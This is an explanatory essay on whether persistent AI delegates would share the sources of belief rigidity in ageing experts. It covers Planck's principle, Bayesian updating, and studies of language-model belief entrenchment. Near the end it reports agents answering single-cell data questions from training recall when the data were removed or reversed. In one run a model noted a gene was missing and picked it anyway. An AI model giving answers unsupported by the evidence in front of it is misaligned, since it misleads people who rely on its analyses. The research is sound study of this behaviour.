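# Whether AI systems share the sources of belief rigidity in ageing human experts

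## The claim about ageing experts, and the argument that AI would be different

Planck's principle is the view that scientific fields accept new ideas mainly because new scientists replace old ones. It is named after Max Planck, the German physicist who founded quantum theory. In *Scientific Autobiography* (1950), Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but wins because they eventually die and the next generation grows up already used to the idea. The popular version is that science advances one funeral at a time. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both used Planck's remark to argue that facts and arguments alone do not bring about scientific revolutions.

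The remark also bears on artificial intelligence. Suppose an institution gives an AI system the power to approve medicines, or to set the assumptions behind a pension fund's forecasts, and sets no end date. Such a system is a persistent AI delegate, meaning an AI system that has authority to decide on others' behalf for an indefinite term and will not die or retire. Its mistakes could therefore persist indefinitely, so a great deal depends on whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes. One hopeful argument is that it would do so more readily than people do, because it has none of the human reasons for clinging to an old view. Whether that is right depends first on whether people do cling to old views as they age, and why.

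Planck's sentence contains three claims: that individual opponents of a new theory rarely change their minds, that most of these opponents are older scientists, and that the field cannot move on until they are gone. Some of these could be true while others are false. A field with many stubborn old scientists might still move quickly because everyone else ignores them, and another might stall even though every old scientist in it has privately changed their mind. Only the first claim concerns belief rigidity, which means changing a belief less than the evidence warrants. Holding firm for good reason is not rigidity, so a full test would need a standard for how much a reasonable person should have changed their belief, which most research on Planck's principle lacks.

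Planck's own experience fits the principle rather badly. His remark came out of a dispute over the second law of thermodynamics and his early work on irreversible heat conduction. Peter Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, found that not much more than ten years passed between Planck's first failed attempts to win a hearing and general acceptance. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work on entropy did much to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

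### Darwin, oxygen and the moving continents

The most direct test of the claim about individuals is to compare scientists' ages with whether and when they accepted a theory that eventually prevailed. *Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) did this for British scientists and Darwin's theory of evolution. For the great majority of those who had accepted the theory by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, age in 1859 bore no relation to how quickly they did so. The small group who still rejected it after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study that traced the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance.

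In chemistry, the link between age and resistance to a new theory changed over time. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies release a substance, phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as a reaction with oxygen. Messeri reviews a study by McCann of papers from 1760 to 1795, in which older authors used the oxygen theory less. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists adopted the theory more readily only after 1785, when the conversion was well under way.

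In geology, the relationship between seniority and acceptance of a new idea reversed over time. Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists active in the 1960s and early 1970s, and identified the year each began research that assumed the continents move. Before 1966, most of the profession regarded that idea as close to heresy, and the few who adopted it were senior scientists. Those who adopted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than non-adopters, and those who adopted it in 1964 were twenty-three years further. Findings from the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes then shifted opinion towards the idea in 1966 and 1967. The gap narrowed and eventually reversed, with adopters earlier in their careers than non-adopters.

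Messeri explains this by risk. Backing a theory that colleagues think absurd can be very risky for a scientist, and those with a secure post and an established name are best placed to take that risk. Once the theory is respectable, the risk fades and motives that favour the young become more important. If this is right, seniority can make it easier as well as harder for a scientist to change sides, and a study that samples only the late stage of a controversy will find more support for Planck's claim than one that samples the beginning.

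Whole fields have also changed their views too quickly for the deaths of older scientists to explain it. The physicist James Trefil estimates that the geologists' switch took less than five years once the data had come in. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2014) uses other cases to argue that Planck was wrong. He writes that most natural philosophers accepted Newton's theory of light within a few years of the *Opticks*, and that chemists accepted oxygen within years of Lavoisier giving the theory a workable form. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston until he died, was an exception.

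That goes a little too far, because every one of these cases concerns a theory that won. A good idea that senior scientists suppressed has no date of acceptance to plot against age. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), agree that tests of this kind have given the principle little support, but they give a reason to look further. Revolutions are rare, and once one has arrived it is very damaging to ignore. Powerful people have far more room to affect what others work on in ordinary research, where no single result settles much.

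### Fields that lose a star

Azoulay and colleagues therefore ran their own test on everyday biomedical research. From 12,935 elite life scientists, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They identified the narrow subfields in which each scientist had recently published, using an algorithm that groups papers by topic, regardless of who cites or works with whom. They then matched these with similar subfields of comparable scientists who lived on. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in a subfield's output after the death and subtracts the change in the matched subfields over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally.

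Papers by the dead star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. That increase kept growing, and five years after the death it was large enough to offset the collaborators' decline. Total output rose by about 5.2 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They drew on more recent science, and most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's work. Their authors were largely outsiders who had done little or nothing in the subfield during the star's lifetime. The two groups of subfields showed no detectable difference in the years before the death, which strengthens the case that the death itself caused the change.

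This is good evidence that a star scientist's death can redirect a field. It is much weaker evidence about the star's own thinking, since nobody measured whether these scientists had held on to mistaken beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep newcomers out. The prospect of challenging a luminary seems to have been enough to deter outsiders, and most of the new entry came in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. A star who was entirely open to argument could have had the same effect. This is positional entrenchment, the persistence of a view because of its holder's power or position, regardless of how the holder thinks. It can also outlive the holder, as fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

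The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics with fresh sources and methods, but they generally did not overturn what the star had believed. Their papers did not radically disrupt the subfield, as judged by a citation measure of how far new work displaces old. The stars had mostly delayed a change of direction, which is milder than delaying the acceptance of a truth they opposed.

### Twelve and a half million careers

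The largest study of age and innovation appeared in *Science* on 7 May 2026. Cui, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, analysed 12.5 million scientists who had published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three papers each. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, an account from the University of Chicago, sets out the definitions. Academic age is the number of years since a scientist's first publication. A paper has novelty if it draws together areas of earlier work that researchers had not previously connected. It has disruption if later papers cite it without citing the work it was built on, as though it had taken that work's place. The disruption index for a paper is

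D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

where n_i counts the later papers that cite the paper and none of its references, n_j those that cite both, and n_k those that cite the references and pass over the paper. A score of 1 means that everyone who used the paper dropped its predecessors.

Cui and colleagues found that as scientists' academic age increases, their papers become more novel but less disruptive. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth dropped sharply with age in every field. The papers that scientists cite also get older over their careers, though slowly. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month with each year of a career, or a little more than three years over forty years. The paper a scientist cites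 most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication.

In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, the sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers are involved and two of them cite it alone, though nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough. In the study's own country data, they found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with 57.5 and 56 per cent of papers scoring above zero. The figure for China was 26.9 per cent, although researchers in all three countries have almost the same average academic age. They suggest that the index may reflect local citing habits. They also dispute Cui and colleagues' claim that the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 pushed American scientists towards older literature, with British scientists as the comparison. The yearly differences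 were statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. In the Web of Science, another citation database, Larrègue and Gingras found almost no difference between the two countries.

The criticism seriously undermines the label "disruption" and the retirement claim, but it does less to undermine the pattern by age, which also appears on other measures. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reworks the comparison with several alternative indices and still finds a decline with academic age, though it doubts, as the two sociologists do, that such indices capture the capacity to produce foundational research. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Pairing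 a young first author with a more experienced last author also made a paper more likely to try out newer ideas, so experience was not simply a handicap. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, also find that young scientists are more open to adopting other people's new ideas.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020, found the usual decline in innovation with age among scientists who stayed specialised, but not among those who kept exploring across fields, who made innovative contributions throughout their careers. Exploring may protect people from the decline, or the people who explore may have been different from the start. In either case, ageing alone does not cause the decline.

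None of these large studies measures whether anyone changed a belief. A chemist of sixty-five may accept every new result and still keep using familiar techniques and citing the papers they learned from. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", but citation counts can't support that strong a claim. Age has a real effect on what scientists work on and cite, but a small one on whether they accept a well-supported theory, and among the geologists before 1966 that second effect was reversed.

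### Five proposed causes

Why age should matter at all is a further question. Five explanations come up again and again.

- Sunk career investment: a scientist who has put decades into one theory stands to lose the value of that work if the theory falls, and so, as Kuhn observed, has an incentive to resist the new one.
- Reputation: admitting a mistake in public may cost the esteem of colleagues, students and funders, and the cost grows with the name one has to lose.
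- Identity: a theory can become part of who a person is, so that giving it up hurts even when nobody else would ever know.
- Cognitive ageing: the brain becomes slower at learning new things in later life, which makes an unfamiliar theory harder to take in.
- Long-settled priors: a prior is the confidence someone holds in a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence, and after forty years of apparent confirmation it may stand so high that one contrary result barely moves it.

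The last of these may not be a fault, since one odd result shouldn't overturn a belief supported by forty years of good evidence.

All five tend to increase together. A scientist of sixty-five has more work at stake than one of thirty, a longer attachment to the theory, an older brain, a longer record of apparent confirmation and usually a bigger reputation. A study that records only years since the first paper cannot separate their effects. Evans, in Steimer's account, calls intellectual ageing "a social as well as a biological process", and that account lists more possible causes. Senior scientists spend time on administration and reviewing that they might have spent reading. Audiences want to hear the work that made a scholar famous. Older peer reviewers steer authors towards literature they already know.

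A few results count somewhat against particular explanations. Cognitive ageing alone cannot explain when the geologists converted, since it would have made the senior ones convert later at every stage. It also fits poorly with the scientists who kept innovating while, and perhaps because, they kept moving between fields. But these results are only hints, and none of the studies isolates one cause and measures its share. That hardly matters for predicting how a sixty-five-year-old will react, but it matters a great deal for a comparison with machines, because a machine might share one of the causes and not the others.

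### Where an AI system's beliefs sit

To study whether an AI system changes its beliefs, it is enough to say that the system believes a claim if it consistently answers and makes decisions as though the claim were true. This definition doesn't address whether the system has any experience. In systems built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, a belief can be stored in the weights, in the context or in agent memory.

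The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them, and a fact such as the boiling point of water generally depends on many of them acting together, so nobody can simply find it and delete it. The context is the text available to the model while it answers: the instructions, any supplied documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier replies. Agent memory, found in systems that work on tasks over many steps or days, consists of notes that the agent stores outside its weights and reads again in later sessions.

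Suppose a delegate decides which blood-pressure drug a health service will pay for. Most of the text in its training favoured an older drug, so its weights incline it to recommend that one. Then a large trial favours a newer drug. If an official puts the trial report into the context, the delegate may switch its recommendation while the report is there. If the next session opens without the report, the delegate can return to the old recommendation, even though nobody has argued for it. A human expert convinced by the trial would normally remain convinced the next day. A note in agent memory recording that the newer drug is now preferable would preserve the change between sessions, but it would also preserve it after a later trial had reversed the finding, unless someone or something corrected the note.

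An AI system can hold different beliefs in different places, and new evidence can change one without changing the others. When new evidence changes the system's confidence in a claim, that update may last for a single answer, for as long as a note is kept, or until someone retrains the network.

It also matters whether the delegate keeps training after it is deployed. If its weights are frozen, nothing it encounters on the job changes the network, and anything it learns has to pass through context or memory. After 3,000 days it still starts from the same weights, so the network itself has not aged, but what it learned in training is more than eight years old. If the delegate keeps training, new material changes the weights, so its starting confidence in a claim can change too. But it then has a developmental history of its own, and networks that train for a very long time can lose plasticity,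 the ability to keep learning new things.

In a mixed case, an operator can replace the model with a newer one every year or so but keep the delegate's authority and perhaps its stored notes. "The AI" in an argument about open-mindedness could mean any of these arrangements, and a claim that holds for one may fail for another.

### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting a persistent AI delegate to be more open to new evidence than human incumbents goes like this:

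1. Experts' resistance to new ideas comes mainly from sunk career investment, reputation, identity, cognitive ageing and long-settled priors.
2. A persistent AI delegate lacks these five things.
3. Nothing else about such a delegate would produce comparable resistance.

Therefore the delegate would update more freely than the experts whose place it takes.

The argument is appealing because an AI system has no pension, professorship or ageing brain, and did not spend its youth on a theory that a rival now threatens. Its operator can also retrain or replace it, while a university cannot do the same with a professor's beliefs. If the proposed causes of resistance in humans are real, removing them should remove the resistance they produce.

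Each premise needs a different kind of support. The first is a claim about people, and because it includes the word "mainly", the five causes can leave some resistance unexplained, but only a little. Evidence that old scientists behave differently from young ones does not establish this premise, since the difference could come from workload or from the deference of others.

The second premise combines five claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. For each cause of rigidity, "lacks" has to mean both that an AI system doesn't have the cause and that nothing else in the system has the same effect. For example, a system with no pride to protect might still have learned, from text that people wrote or from how people rated its answers, to defend a position as a proud person would.

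The third premise is the hardest to support because doing so requires showing that something does not exist. Someone defending it would have to check the weights, the notes an agent leaves for itself, and the delegate's goals for sources of resistance that no human expert has. They would also have to consider the delegate's position, since the biomedical stars seem to have held back their fields even though no one has shown that their minds were closed.

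The conclusion that AI would update "more freely" can be read in two ways. It could mean that an AI delegate changes its beliefs more readily for any reason, or that it changes them more when the evidence warrants it and keeps them when it does not. The argument is worth making only on the second reading. Under the first, a delegate could drop a well-founded belief whenever somebody pushed, and no one should want such a delegate deciding which medicines to approve.

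## When refusing to change one's mind is reasonable

Of the five proposed causes of experts' resistance to changing their minds, only long-settled priors would also affect a perfectly reasonable person. Anyone who accuses an expert of rigidity therefore needs a way to work out how much the evidence should have changed the expert's mind. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of this approach's core ideas to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes.

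In words, the rule is that confidence in a claim after seeing some evidence should depend on how confident one was beforehand, and on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it was overall. In symbols, with H standing for the claim and E for what was seen:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, and P(H|E) is the confidence one should have in H after seeing E. P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is its probability whether or not H is true. The rule is easier to use with odds:

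P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The first bracket on the right is the strength of the evidence, and the second is the prior odds. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used a version of this equation to test fairly small language models. All of the models updated less than the rule requires.

Suppose two doctors are judging whether an older blood-pressure drug is better than a newer one. The senior doctor has followed decades of trials and puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the older drug, while a recent graduate puts them at 1 to 1. A new trial then produces a result that is five times as likely if the older drug is not better as if it is. Both doctors should divide their odds by five, which leaves the senior doctor at about 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, and the graduate at 1 to 5, or 17 per cent.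 Both have given the trial the correct weight, even though the senior doctor's estimate fell by only 4 percentage points and the graduate's by 33.

A small change of mind is therefore poor evidence of bias. A better test is whether the senior doctor treats evidence on both sides alike. A biased doctor might divide the odds by only two after this trial, but multiply them by five after an equally good trial that favoured the older drug. Bayes' rule also takes the prior as given, so a doctor could apply it correctly to each new trial and still be wrong because the original 99 to 1 rested on a misreading of earlier trials.

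### A thousand trials against ten

A strong prior can also mislead someone who has read all the old evidence correctly. An expert might have seen a treatment succeed in 900 of 1,000 trials, and a newcomer in 9 of 10, so both estimate its success rate at 0.9. The true rate then falls to 0.5, perhaps because the disease has changed, and both see 50 successes in 100 new trials.

If each of them pools all the trials they have seen, the estimate is total successes divided by total trials:

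- Expert: (900 + 50) / (1,000 + 100) = 0.86
- Newcomer: (9 + 50) / (10 + 100) = 0.54

A full Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely gives the same figures to two decimal places. The newcomer's estimate is nearly right and the expert's is badly wrong, although the expert knows far more about the treatment. If the new trials continue to succeed half the time, the newcomer needs 70 of them to bring the estimate down to 0.55, while the expert needs 7,000.

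The expert calculated correctly, and pooling all 1,100 trials would have been the better policy if the rate had stayed the same. If the rate were still 0.9 but the next 100 trials happened to include only 84 successes, a moderately unlucky run, the expert's estimate would slip to 0.89, while the newcomer's would fall to 0.85. A long record is useful because it limits the effect of a bad run. The expert's only mistake in the original case is assuming that all 1,100 trials reflect the same underlying rate.

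The expert is much better placed than the newcomer to discover that the rate has changed. One hypothesis is that the rate never changed, and another is that it switched just before the last 100 trials to a new value, which could have been anything from 0 to 1. The expert's results are about a billion billion times more likely under the second hypothesis than under the first, while the newcomer's are only about seven times more likely. Even an expert who had put the chance of such a switch at one in a million should now be practically certain that it happened, and could ignore the old trials and estimate 0.5. A newcomer with the same prior would still think that nothing had changed, and would be close to the right answer mostly because they had so few old trials to distort their estimate.

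But the expert can notice the switch only if they have kept the results in order. Someone who is certain that the rate is fixed needs only the two totals, and 950 successes in 1,100 trials looks like the ordinary record of a treatment that works 86 per cent of the time. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) models how such errors can persist. In this model, people neglect information that seems irrelevant according to their mistaken picture of the world, and some mistakes persist because the neglected information would have exposed them.

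An expert who can't test for a switch can give each trial less weight as it gets older. If each trial loses 1 per cent of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the whole record never counts for more than about 100 new trials. The expert's estimate then falls to 0.65 after the 100 new trials and to 0.52 after 300, at which point pooling would still give 0.81. A simpler method is to count each of the original 1,000 trials as a tenth of a new one.

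Discounting makes estimates less accurate when the world is stable, because it throws away good evidence. For each method, the table shows the estimate after the 100 new trials and the typical error (the standard deviation of the estimate) if the rate had stayed at 0.9.

| Learner and method | Estimate after the rate falls to 0.5 | Typical error if the rate had stayed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, all trials count equally | 0.86 | 0.009 |
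| Expert, old trials count one tenth | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| Expert, trials lose 1 per cent of their weight at each step | 0.65 | 0.021 |
| Newcomer, all trials count equally | 0.54 | 0.029 |

In this example, the faster a method adapts, the less accurate it is in stable times. If nothing changed, the error of the expert who pools would keep shrinking as more trials came in, whereas with a steady 1 per cent discount it would level off at about 0.021. The best discount rate depends on how often the world changes, which the learner also has to estimate. A learner should barely discount old measurements of the boiling point of water, but should heavily discount old figures for how often an antibiotic cures an infection, since bacteria become resistant.

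### Predictable changes of mind

In most real disputes there are no neat trials to count, so nobody can calculate how far a person should have moved. Researchers can still check for one sign of poor updating: a reasonable agent cannot predict the direction of its own next update. A forecaster who is 60 per cent confident today, and who expects to be 70 per cent confident on average after tomorrow's news, already has reason to be at 70 per cent. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

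E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0, for every p between 0 and 1

Here b_prior is the agent's confidence before the update, Δb is the change in confidence, and E is the average over everything the agent thinks might happen. "Direction" is slightly loose, because the property concerns the average change, and a rise can still be more likely than a fall. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis might order a test with a nine-in-ten chance of raising that to 95 per cent and a one-in-ten chance of lowering it to 45 per cent. Their confidence will probably rise, but the possible fall is nine times as large, so the average change is zero.

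He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test for language models. They fitted a straight line to a model's changes of confidence over many questions:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

The constant β₀ allows for a general drift up or down, and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. If updates are unrelated to the model's starting belief, the slope should be close to zero. A positive slope means the model tends to become more confident in what it already thought likely, relative to what it thought unlikely, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

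They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains. The first used forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second used contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. In the third, the models decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. After each step, a separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the probability of the answer.

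With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on the contested opinions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±0.01. A slope of 0.103 means that if a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its average change will be about 0.05 higher on the first. This drift occurs in a single step of reasoning and could add up over a long chain.

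Instructions to think critically hardly helped. The average slope was 0.075 without them, 0.072 when He and colleagues told the models to be wary of their first opinion, and 0.082 when they told the models to argue only for what they already believed. When the models debated, none of the 18 slopes in forecasting differed reliably from zero, but all 18 in paper review were positive, and one reached 0.25.

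But a positive slope can have a more innocent cause. A model's first estimates may be too close to one half given the information it already has, in which case reasoning that merely corrected them would push high estimates up and low ones down. If every first estimate were 7 per cent too close to one half, and reasoning fixed this perfectly, the slope would be 1/0.93 − 1, or about 0.075, the same as the average He and colleagues found with no special instruction. The judge's early ratings could also be too close to one half, since it gives its own view as an outside observer and has read very little of the argument at the start. Other judge models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72, but these correlations would stay high even if every judge's early ratings were too close to one half.

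The forecasting results are hard to explain by timidity alone. Because the outcomes are known, He et al. could measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers one half scores 0.25. Set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with one slightly worse. If reasoning had only been correcting timid estimates, it should have improved the forecasts. He et al. did not find the same link with accuracy in paper review, and the contested opinions have no correct answers to compare with, so timidity could still explain the results in those two areas.

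Noise in the first estimate has the opposite effect. An estimate that is too high by chance will tend to fall at the next reading, and one that is too low will tend to rise, which pushes the slope down. If random error accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in first estimates, a perfect reasoner would score −0.05, and a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.09. A score near zero could therefore mean that entrenchment and noise have cancelled out. Some results are odd in any case. In paper review, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had clearly negative slopes (−0.086 and −0.149) when instructed to argue only for their existing belief, an instruction that should produce the highest slopes.

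The score also misses the simplest kind of rigidity, in which a model never changes its estimate. Such a model has Δb = 0 on every question, so its slope is zero, the same as a perfect reasoner's. The score can detect reasoning that moves a model further towards its starting view. He and colleagues studied only the models' own reasoning, with no search for new evidence, so their results don't show how models respond to data that contradict their estimates. Testing that needs a different kind of experiment.

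### Experience without decline

Psychologists have found a similar pull towards the first idea in people, and it appears to require neither old age nor a career to protect. They call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. A familiar solution comes to mind and stops people from finding a better one. In Abraham Luchins's original experiments, people practised on five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which could be solved by the same long method. When they were then given a puzzle that only a shorter method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not practised.

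Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, looked for the effect in strong chess players. They gave the players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence, and the other was less familiar and took three moves. All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something quicker. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, as did 18 per cent of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank below them. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter solution found it.

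Much weaker players, who saw only the second version, did about as well on it as the experts had done on the first. By this comparison, the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of chess skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game. Twelve other experts underestimated the effect, predicting that 59 per cent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter mate. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later eye-tracking experiment in which Candidate Masters kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate while they believed they were searching for alternatives.

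But the same experiments are evidence against the idea that expertise makes people inflexible, because the best players were the least affected. Every Grandmaster found the three-move mate. Their greater knowledge seems to have helped them notice it, since they spent no longer searching than the players who failed.

The effect also depends on the familiar move being good. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts, whose average age was only 30, and 17 novices. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold also found that the time players spend looking at the familiar area can exaggerate their fixation, because some who had found the best move kept returning to that area to plan what would follow.

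Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why scientists and political experts disregard evidence against their theories, but this remains a conjecture. The chess players had no evidence against the smothered mate, which did win the game. They only failed to look for something better. The experts in Sheridan and Reingold's study avoided a familiar move once it clearly failed. The effect is therefore a better model of an expert who never encounters contrary evidence than of one who sees it and refuses to change their mind.

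Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, proposed the idea of cognitive entrenchment, which he defines as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas". A schema is an organised body of knowledge about how some part of the world works, and Dane suggests that frequent use helps make an expert's schemas stable. He doesn't consider entrenchment inevitable, because he thinks it also depends on the person's working environment and where they direct their attention.

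Some of the best evidence for entrenchment comes from studies of rule changes, which resemble the fall in the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes three experiments in which new tax rules interfered with the reasoning of experienced practitioners, while students on an introductory course learned them quickly. In a study of bridge players, experts had more trouble than novices adapting when the experimenters changed the deep structure of the game. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices, and Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is no longer the one in which these players were experts.

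There are also objections to Dane's idea. In *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, Phan and Ngu (2021) argue that sticking to stable schemas can save time and mental effort, though they offer no data. *A Theory of Mental Frameworks* explains that researchers also distinguish routine experts, who struggle in new situations, from adaptive experts, who rework what they know to fit them. If both kinds exist, expertise alone cannot explain inflexibility.

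Güss, Edelstein and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving*. They had 25 small-business owners and 115 students run a simulated chocolate company for up to 19 simulated months. The owners, who were 48 on average, changed their advertising and staffing almost every month, while the students, mostly in their twenties, did so every second or third month. More frequent changes went with better financial results. The older and more experienced group was more flexible, but the study was small, and people can change course often without good reason.

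Skill alone does not reliably make people rigid, and age-related decline is a separate matter. The effect of a long record is more dependable because it follows from arithmetic. Any person, spreadsheet or AI system that gives every trial equal weight needs as many new trials as it has old ones to move its estimate halfway from the old rate to the new. In the example, the expert's estimate reaches 0.7 after 1,000 new trials and the newcomer's after ten.

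Retirement limits how much evidence a human expert can accumulate. A successor usually starts with less experience, so replacing old experts with young ones is a crude way of discounting old evidence, and it discards good evidence along with the outdated. A persistent AI delegate that pooled everything it had ever seen would have no such limit. If the rate it was estimating changed after two centuries of steady work, its estimate would take another two centuries at the same pace to move halfway to the new rate. Its designers could avoid this by having it discount older evidence or test for change, but they would have to do so deliberately, because a long record slows updating in any learner that pools it, human or AI.

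## Whether current models follow evidence against what they learned in training

A language model's training text contains a long record of earlier evidence. If the model pooled that record with a new study, as the expert in the example pooled 1,100 trials, the study could hardly change its conclusion. But a model with frozen weights does not pool evidence this way, and nothing fixes how much a new study in its context will count. Researchers have reported cases where new evidence counted for almost nothing, and others where it counted for so much that the model in effect ignored decades of earlier results.

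To tell whether a model worked out an answer from the data or recalled it from training, researchers have to alter the data and see whether the answer changes. Checking whether the answer is correct isn't enough, because much of what a model learned in training is true, so it could reach the right answer either way.

### Datasets with the answer reversed

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with AI agents that analyse biological data by writing and running code. They took the questions from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. The data files from these studies record how active each gene is in each cell. Twenty-two of the questions could be answered by computing one simple statistic from the supplied file. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the data did not support the official answer, which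 left 18.

Zhang and Li made three altered versions of each file. A "null" version shuffles the cells and genes and renames the samples, which leaves the right answer unchanged. A "withdrawal" removes the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question, and a "flip" makes the data support a different option. They chose the statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every altered file to confirm that the edit had worked.

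One question was which gene marked endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a study of the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the file, and the flip swaps its values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so PAX7 looks like the endothelial marker. All 16 runs on the original file gave PECAM1, as did all 16 on the file without it and 11 of the 16 on the swapped file. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

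To summarise such results, Zhang and Li defined evidence-grounded accuracy, which credits a correct answer only if the agent also responds to both kinds of change:

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c\* and (a(E_w) ≠ a(E) or flag(E_w)) and a(E_f) = c′]

Here a(·) is the agent's answer on a given file. E is the original file, E_w is the version with the evidence withdrawn, and E_f is the flipped version. In the answers, c\* is the correct one and c′ is the option that the flipped data support. The term flag(E_w) means that the agent reported that the data could not support an answer.

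On average, the three Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the data, and 83 per cent with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent. The table gives the percentages for each agent. Biomni, a biomedical agent program, ran on Claude Sonnet 5 here.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
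|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | not run | 67 | 39 |

Chance variation between runs does not explain the gap, because answers on the null files matched those on the originals 98 per cent of the time, as often as two runs on the same file matched each other. Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. With only six agents, the correlation between the two measures was not statistically significant, so the result does not establish that models which know more follow the data less.

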